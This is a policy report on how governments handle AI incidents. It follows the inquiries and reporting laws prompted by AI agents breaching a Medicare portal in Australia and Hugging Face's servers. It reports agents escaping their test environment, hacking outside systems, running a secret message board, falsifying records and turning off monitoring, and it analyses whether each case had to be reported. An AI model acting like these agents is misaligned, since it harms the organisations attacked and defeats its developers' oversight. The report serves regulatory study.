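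The email also went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and it described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Nobody at Services Australia noticed it that day. Staff found it during a routine sweep on the afternoon of 11 September, started checking it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but the government also caused some of the delay.

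The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials. It said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of the model accessing them, but the public apology 18 days later said that the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or its staff may have used "credentials" in two senses. An agency that relied on the email alone would have had little reason to change its passwords.

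### From the prime minister's call to the hearing

Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable", as Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). The next day his department published terms of reference for a rapid review. He has since said that he also told Altman so directly. OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September (29 September in Australia), five days after the breach became public. It had taken at least 29 days to notify the government privately.

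OpenAI said in the apology that it had added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. It also offered to help strengthen Australia's cyber defences, which may be useful but does not address why the agent broke in.

Parliament had set up a joint select committee on AI in August, before anyone in the government knew about the breach. The committee heard from OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney on 6 October.

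Reports conflict on whether the committee summoned or invited the two companies' chief executives. "Invited" is the better word, because people who receive a binding summons cannot normally decline it and nominate a colleague. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Anthropic sent its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, and its international envoy, Jeffrey Bleich.

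A binding summons would not have achieved much more. Australian parliamentary committees commonly have the power to order people in the country to attend and produce documents. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows either house to punish contempt with up to six months in prison, or with a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. But these powers cannot compel someone in San Francisco to attend. The committee could summon an Australian employee of OpenAI, who might know very little about a test that colleagues ran in California.

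Canada had already run into the limits of such powers in 2019, when a committee of its House of Commons summoned Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and neither came. The committee then issued an open summons that would apply if either of them entered Canada.

Kwon probably went to Sydney because of OpenAI's commercial interest in Australia. Pearlman describes OpenAI and Anthropic as seeking public acceptance for data centres and research labs there. The public was already wary before it heard about Medicare. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. But the government also wants the investment, and Altman could take that into account when judging how angry it was likely to be if he did not go himself.

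### What Kwon told the committee

Kwon began by apologising. He said OpenAI had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had now learned that it was better to notify people even with partial information and to make sure the news reached several parts of government. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) gives the fullest account of his evidence. Pearlman adds that Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches, with regular updates.

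The reason he gave for the delay has some merit. First reports of security incidents are often wrong, and OpenAI's email seems to have been wrong about the credentials even after four weeks. But Services Australia could have closed the hole knowing only that its public reporting page let strangers run commands, and OpenAI very probably knew this by 12 August.

In his most important admission, Kwon agreed with the committee's suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Services Australia had not caught the intrusion in almost three months. Most breach-reporting laws put the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the breach, but an organisation cannot report a breach it does not know about. In this case, only OpenAI, whose agent had broken in, was in a position to report it.

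Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents involving misaligned agents, meaning agents that take actions their users did not intend. The much lower count of public disclosures in California's complaint is consistent with this figure, because one incident can affect many organisations and private notices are not public disclosures.

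OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for further cases, using its own models, run on around 7,000 dedicated processors, to review much of the material. That is roughly US$3 per processor per hour, so computing time may account for most of the bill. Kwon said the search would go back to November 2025. He also said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". That figure is difficult to check because the company decides what counts as alignment.

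The search for past incidents is the most substantial step Kwon described. OpenAI began it after the Hugging Face breach, not because of Australian pressure, and it turned up the Medicare incident in August. The Australian government can more plausibly take credit for OpenAI's new promise of early notification, which came after the prime minister complained about the lack of it.

Anthropic's witnesses said the company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. Orr said that if the company had found one, it would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Both companies told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting, which was easy to agree to before anyone had proposed a deadline, a threshold or a penalty.

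The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also proposed requiring companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This would give the government leverage over foreign companies that a summons does not, but only over those that want to train models in the country.

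### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the government's review with help from the cyber security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. They did not include a technical investigation of the model or of OpenAI's testing, so the government's main inquiry into the incident largely examined the government itself.

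PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, but described its later engagement as constructive. It said that the government "should demand major improvements" in how AI companies report incidents. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which worked for malicious attacks but gave officials no good way to recognise this new kind of incident. As a result, officials did not consider its wider implications early on.

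Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, was more positive, saying the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". That claim is hard to reconcile with an agency's failure to notice the break-in until OpenAI pointed it out.

On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the review itself, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, but has since published it.

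Recommendation 3, one of the three that bear most directly on the next incident, is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. This wording avoids the weakness that Sidhu and colleagues found in most official definitions, which apply only after harm has occurred. A threshold based on the agent's behaviour would have covered the Medicare breach, which did so little harm that a threshold based on damage might have missed it.

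Recommendation 4, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for AI developers who disclose them. The model is Australia's existing "limited use" protection, which restricts what officials may do with information that companies volunteer about cyber attacks.

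Recommendation 8 is that the Attorney-General's Department and other agencies consider changes to the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. Another is a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the agent to break in, so the dispute would instead be over what counts as a reasonable step.

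Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension, because a new offence gives companies another reason not to disclose an embarrassing near miss. Drafters can reconcile the two, for instance by barring prosecutors from using a company's report as evidence but letting them gather other evidence. Whether companies trust this arrangement will depend on the details.

### What Australia has actually decided

Parliament has enacted none of this. Albanese went further than the review when he announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to enforce significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that he said new standards will require companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents. But according to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian wrote that the government would "consider" this requirement and five others. The government plans to introduce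 its bill in 2027.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to notify the government rapidly of incidents | Announced for the 2027 bill; recommendation 3 itself asks the government only to consider it |
| AI safety regulator with significant penalties | Announced for the 2027 bill |
| Independent evaluation of models | Announced for the 2027 bill, with the AI Safety Institute doing the assessments |
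| Legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses | Accepted as something to explore |
| Criminal penalties and a "failure to prevent" offence | Accepted as options to consider |
| Staff exchanges and closer technical contact with AI companies | Accepted; needs no new law |

Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits the government to very little. The regulator and the duty to notify are firmer because the prime minister has publicly committed to them, but a bill can still change a great deal in parliament.

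A duty to notify would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the moment it knew of the incident, the notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the company sent it. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. Another planned obligation, to maintain security controls through all stages of development and deployment, might have shortened that period if someone had checked that the controls worked.

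The proposed criminal laws are less certain to cover a case like this one. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. When reporters asked Albanese whether the proposed laws would have covered it, he did not answer directly. A court would have to decide whether running commands on a server and copying some files was "harmful conduct" when the prime minister had called the consequences minor. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such rich companies enough to matter.

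The Australian Computer Society raised the more practical question of where the government would find people who could test advanced models and investigate serious incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A regulator without such people would have to take companies' explanations on trust, as the ministers in Ottawa did.

### How far the promised repairs hold up

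OpenAI has explained what the agent was doing in the Medicare portal and has said that the agent lacked some of the usual safeguards. It has not shown why a model that cannot find a statistic starts attacking the website, behaviour that looks like the same persistence its agents displayed against Hugging Face. The Australian review was not designed to determine the cause, so the public has only the company's account on this point.

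In Canada the immediate cause was simpler. Staff decided that the account did not meet the threshold for calling the police. But the conversations that came to light in September suggest that the chatbot's own safeguards also failed, a failure that the company had not explained to the minister.

Some of OpenAI's promised changes are easier to check than others. Kwon told the Australian committee that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. An evaluator with access could test this by trying to trigger the monitoring. His promise to notify victims "immediately" sets no deadline in hours, and OpenAI decides when it knows enough to call something a breach, so it could keep the promise and still notify them late. The Canadian promise to refer more cases to the police has the same weakness.

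No independent tester is publicly known to have checked any of these changes. The easiest one for an outsider to verify is the repair Services Australia had to make to its own server, because the agency confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission and can try the same route again. OpenAI's notice was late, but it made that repair possible, and the same may be true for many of the other organisations the company contacted. Kwon's advice that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites is sound, though awkward coming from a company that had just broken into one.

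The two cases offer some early evidence on whether such lessons last. In February, OpenAI faced a public scandal for not telling the authorities something important it knew, and it promised to tell them sooner in future. In August, it learned that its agent had broken into a government server, and again it did not tell the authorities for at least four weeks. The team that decides when to report a violent user is probably not the team that handles security breaches, so the security team may never have heard about the promise. But the Canadian ministers had asked about one kind of warning, and OpenAI seems to have changed its policy only for that kind.

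## The European Union's reporting duty in its first test

The European Union already had a law requiring AI companies to report incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while Australia is still preparing one. The EU's reporting requirement took effect in August 2025. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI a year before the breach. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU, but by mid-September it had not reported an earlier episode involving RubyGems, a public software registry.

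### Who must report, and what

The reporting duty in the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in this group. The duty also covers non-European companies that offer such models in the EU. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, mentions a transition period for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, but the models in the 2026 incidents were released later or had never gone on sale.

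Article 55 obliges these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against cyberattack. They must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

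Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results. There must be an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

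DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or have no definition at all.

The list does not mention hacking. The Commission partly filled this gap in July 2025, when its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models added serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they are not binding. A court could still decide that an intrusion is not a serious incident if it causes none of the four harms.

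The Act also sets no deadline in days for the report. The specific deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

| Kind of harm | Deadline for the first report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
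| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it had the same legal duty but no fixed deadline.

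A separate duty in Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, points out that the high-risk rules are not yet in force and the main ones for such systems start in December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is about those systems and does not govern OpenAI's reports. But it interprets the same definition of a serious incident, so it gives some idea of how officials might read that definition.

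### What the AI Office can do about a breach of the duty

The Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year. According to Tech Policy Press, the obligations began in 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only in August 2026. Those powers took effect on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach.

Officials can now demand technical records, examine how models work, question company staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The Commission has also set up confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds that regulators can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model.

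The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The office has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

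### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company. On any ordinary reading, this was an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and the agents directly caused the intrusion. It is less clear which of the four harms it led to.

Nobody was hurt. Many developers depend on Hugging Face, and EU law can treat cloud services as critical infrastructure. But the disruption would have to be both serious and irreversible, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines. The argument that the incident caused serious harm to property has a similar weakness. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), in its summary of the draft guidance on high-risk systems, lists permanence among the factors that determine whether property damage is serious. The agents ran code on dozens of servers, and the cleanup was expensive, but there was no known permanent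 damage.

The argument from fundamental rights is better, but it depends on whether the five customer datasets the agents reached contained personal data. If they did, the intrusion may have infringed EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

The guidelines provide the simplest route to a reporting duty, because breaking into another company's servers is a cyberattack. OpenAI linked its agents' activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 25 July under the Code's five-day deadline. OpenAI publicly admitted the breach on 21 July, so it knew enough to meet that deadline. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because neither the company nor the Commission has published the date of the report.

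In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the agents had got into one server, looked around and left without opening a dataset, OpenAI's controls would have failed in the same way, and the agents would have been just as prone to attack a third party. But it would be very hard to find any of the four harms, and the duty to report would rest only on the non-binding guidelines.

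The contrary reading is that the Act did not apply to the breach because it happened during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) say that it therefore does not cover testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is still in testing. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but in the Act that term refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory, which describes an escape poorly.

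The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties begin with a model's first big training run and end only when the company retires the model. This makes sense as policy, because an agent can do as much damage before release as after. The Commission can defend this position more easily for the small share of the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, than for the rest, so it would have a harder case if a breach involved only unreleased models.

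OpenAI reported the breach anyway, so nobody has had to decide whether the duty applied. The report does not settle that question. The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that is unsure can file without conceding that the duty applies.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

Programmers use RubyGems to share packages of code written in the Ruby language. On 11 September independent security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A week later Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI but said the company had sent no formal report.

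OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit any flaw.

By OpenAI's account, it had nothing serious to report. By the researchers' account, the agents attempted an attack, which is alarming, but a failed attempt does not lead to any of the four harms. The guidelines would make the attempt reportable only if officials treated it as a serious cybersecurity breach in itself. Soares says the Act required the missing report. Euractiv says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, which seems the safer view while OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts conflict.

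OpenAI's agents had also turned a dormant German-language wiki into a message board, much like the one they built inside the company's package service. Hennis, a compliance consultant, checked the wiki incident against the four harms and found that only harm to property was arguable. OpenAI said on 5 September that its disclosure practices needed to expand, thereby accepting that it should have disclosed something the law probably did not require it to report.

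Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis writes that the Commission had confirmed a report on it. Euractiv, which was in direct contact with the Commission, says there was none. Euractiv is probably right, and the Commission may have been discussing the report on Hugging Face.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the one breach it is known to have reported was also the worst. Another possible explanation is that Hugging Face had already made its breach public, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet, whereas hardly anyone outside the company knew about the RubyGems episode until the researchers published their account. OpenAI may not have known about it either, because it began searching its old records only after the Hugging Face breach. That would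 explain why it sent no report in May, but not why there was still none on 18 September, a week after the researchers' account came out. If the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a five-day reporting period starting from that publication would have ended on 16 September.

The Code deals with such episodes indirectly. Hennis notes that the Act does not mention near misses, but that the Code requires a company to reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI could therefore have to reconsider its safeguards after the RubyGems incident without having to report what had happened. The Code also suggests that companies watch software repositories and public forums for signs of how people are using their models. RubyGems is a software repository and the wiki was a public forum, but outside researchers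 exposed the RubyGems incident and Reuters broke the news of the wiki incident.

### The requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. It sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said that one question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

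By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the attacks (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The Commission also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

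Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation, and other outlets repeated the word. The word fairly describes what the officials were doing, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Its spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

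A company that receives a request for information under the Act must answer, and the Commission can fine it for an incomplete or misleading reply. The request is therefore closer to California's subpoena than to the letters from members of Congress. But a request does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and by 6 December the Commission had announced no finding, corrective order or fine over the breaches.

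According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could open the investigations in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would not need to show that a "serious incident" had occurred, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is a separate part of Article 55. The Commission's list of systemic risks would also support the case, since it includes loss of control and cyber offence (Fortune, 2026). But the companies could argue that the Act does not cover research.

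### What came to light, and what changed

The public has learned very little from the duty. The AI Office has not published OpenAI's report, and no known fact about the Hugging Face breach can be traced to it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the businesses that agents had breached and government evaluators.

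The public learned only one thing because of the reporting duty, which was that OpenAI had sent no report on RubyGems. When the law requires reports, a journalist can ask the regulator whether a particular one arrived. Without the duty, OpenAI's silence about RubyGems would have been only a decision not to publicize it.

Officials may have learned more than the public, but their questions suggest that they still lacked a good deal of information. In the autumn, months after OpenAI had reported the biggest incident, the Commission was still asking how many there had been. If a company reports only the incidents it considers serious, its regulator won't know the total. California's attorney general did get a total, of more than 80 losses of control, but through his investigation. California also has a reporting law, but GovAI points out that officials there said the Hugging Face breach fell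 below its threshold.

There is also little sign that the duty has changed anything inside a company. OpenAI published its main package of repairs on 26 August, the same week as the Commission's first requests, so the requests are very unlikely to have prompted it. On 16 September it announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster. The Commission had warned the industry earlier that month to take incident reports seriously, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier had called them "not just a tick-box". But OpenAI had already promised the framework on 5 September, when it confirmed Reuters' story about the wiki, so the press coverage is a more likely cause than the Commission's warning.

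The Commission also said in September that it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control methods. These talks may have had some influence that outsiders cannot see. They are also informal pressure, which companies may take more seriously now that the same officials can fine them.

GovAI observes that the EU regime does not require an outside investigation of an incident, so METR reviewed the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI agreed to it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal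 from the market.

An order to remove a model from the market would have little effect if the company had never put it on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut one model down and is now using another. He suggested that regulators might instead restrict internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem. An inspector could check compliance with such an order fairly easily. But if OpenAI challenged it, the Commission would have to convince a court that the Act covers a model that is not on the market.

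## Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's reporting law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials concluded that it did not cover the breach. New York and Illinois have passed laws with essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, and both take effect on 1 January 2027.

### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Both must report critical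 safety incidents, but only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so.

In California, a company must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

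A report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could provide all of this without investigating the cause or describing any repairs.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymous, aggregated information, according to Counsel Stack's text of the reporting section. The office has not yet had to publish anything, so outsiders have no official count of the reports it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

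Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation (provisions summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods, 2025). Violations include failing to file a required report, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, failing to follow their own published safety framework. That framework must describe how the company manages the risk of a model getting round oversight during internal use. Large developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use about every three months.

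These duties apply even when an incident is not serious enough to report, so the attorney general could still penalise a company for neglecting its framework. California makes a similar allegation, about missing monitoring, in its suit against OpenAI, but under general consumer-protection law.

SB 53 also protects a small group of whistleblowers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

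An engineer who only maintained OpenAI's package service, and noticed in May that agents were leaving each other notes there, would probably not be a covered employee. An outside tester probably wouldn't be either, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, but it may have been hard to say which law the notes violated.

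### The Hugging Face breach and the four categories

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things.

| Category | What happened in the Hugging Face breach | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changing or stealing them, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and reached five customer datasets | Any known access to a frontier model's weights; death or injury |
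| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Agents escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of about 700 agents | Death or injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Agents set up a secret message board, got onto the internet and falsified some records | Arguably, proof of the increased risk |

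The incident nearly fits the second category, but its scale was too small. A catastrophic risk must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did two of these three things, but cleaning up a few dozen servers costs far less than a billion dollars.

The fourth category comes closest to covering this incident because it requires no injury or damage. The statute's exclusion for evaluations applies only to those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, implies a broader exclusion by describing SB 53 as covering incidents that happen outside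 an evaluation, which would rule this one out.

It remains unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls. They communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, but they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and the falsified records METR found all appeared to be small trials. It is also unclear whether they demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", for which the Act provides no measure. Hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company looks like evidence of increased risk, but OpenAI could answer that nothing in the attack came close to killing fifty people. A lawyer could advise the company in good faith that it had nothing to report, and a determined regulator could dispute that advice.

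California officials did not dispute it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts 16 days later, so Snow may not have known about the falsified records, which are the best evidence for the fourth category. But the office kept this position in September, when its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company.

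State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, replied that his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. His claim is plausible, because an earlier draft of SB 1047 on the legislation database LegiPlex required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model, though legislators changed the bill several times before the veto. Newsom's spokesperson pointed out that Newsom later signed SB 53, and said that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

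The other breaches of 2026 fall short for similar reasons. No one is known to have been injured in the Medicare intrusion, Anthropic's four cases or the incident in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta add that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

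The incident OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents turned off monitoring, may fit the fourth category better than the Hugging Face breach, because those agents were working inside the company. Someone would still have to show that the agents had used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. On 30 November Fischer and Presta wrote that no breakout had "clearly" met the bar. The qualifier is needed because a company might have reported a borderline case without the public knowing.

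### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The final version lowers these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

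Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Hugging Face disclosed its breach ten days later, so Illinois legislators could not have taken it into account when they copied California's definition.

The table compares California's law with the final texts of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

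| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
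| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except the safety framework and audits (1 January 2028) |
| First public summary due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The 72 hours begin when the developer has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's period can also begin when the developer determines that one has occurred. This wording makes it harder for a company to justify a delay as OpenAI did in Australia, by saying that it had waited to understand more of the facts. In all three states, a company can amend its report later.

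The shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI publicly admitted the breach the day after it linked its agents to the breach, well within either deadline. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency after both deadlines would have expired, but neither would have applied because the incident did not fit any of the four categories. Even a qualifying report would have gone to an American state office, with no guarantee that it would alert Services Australia.

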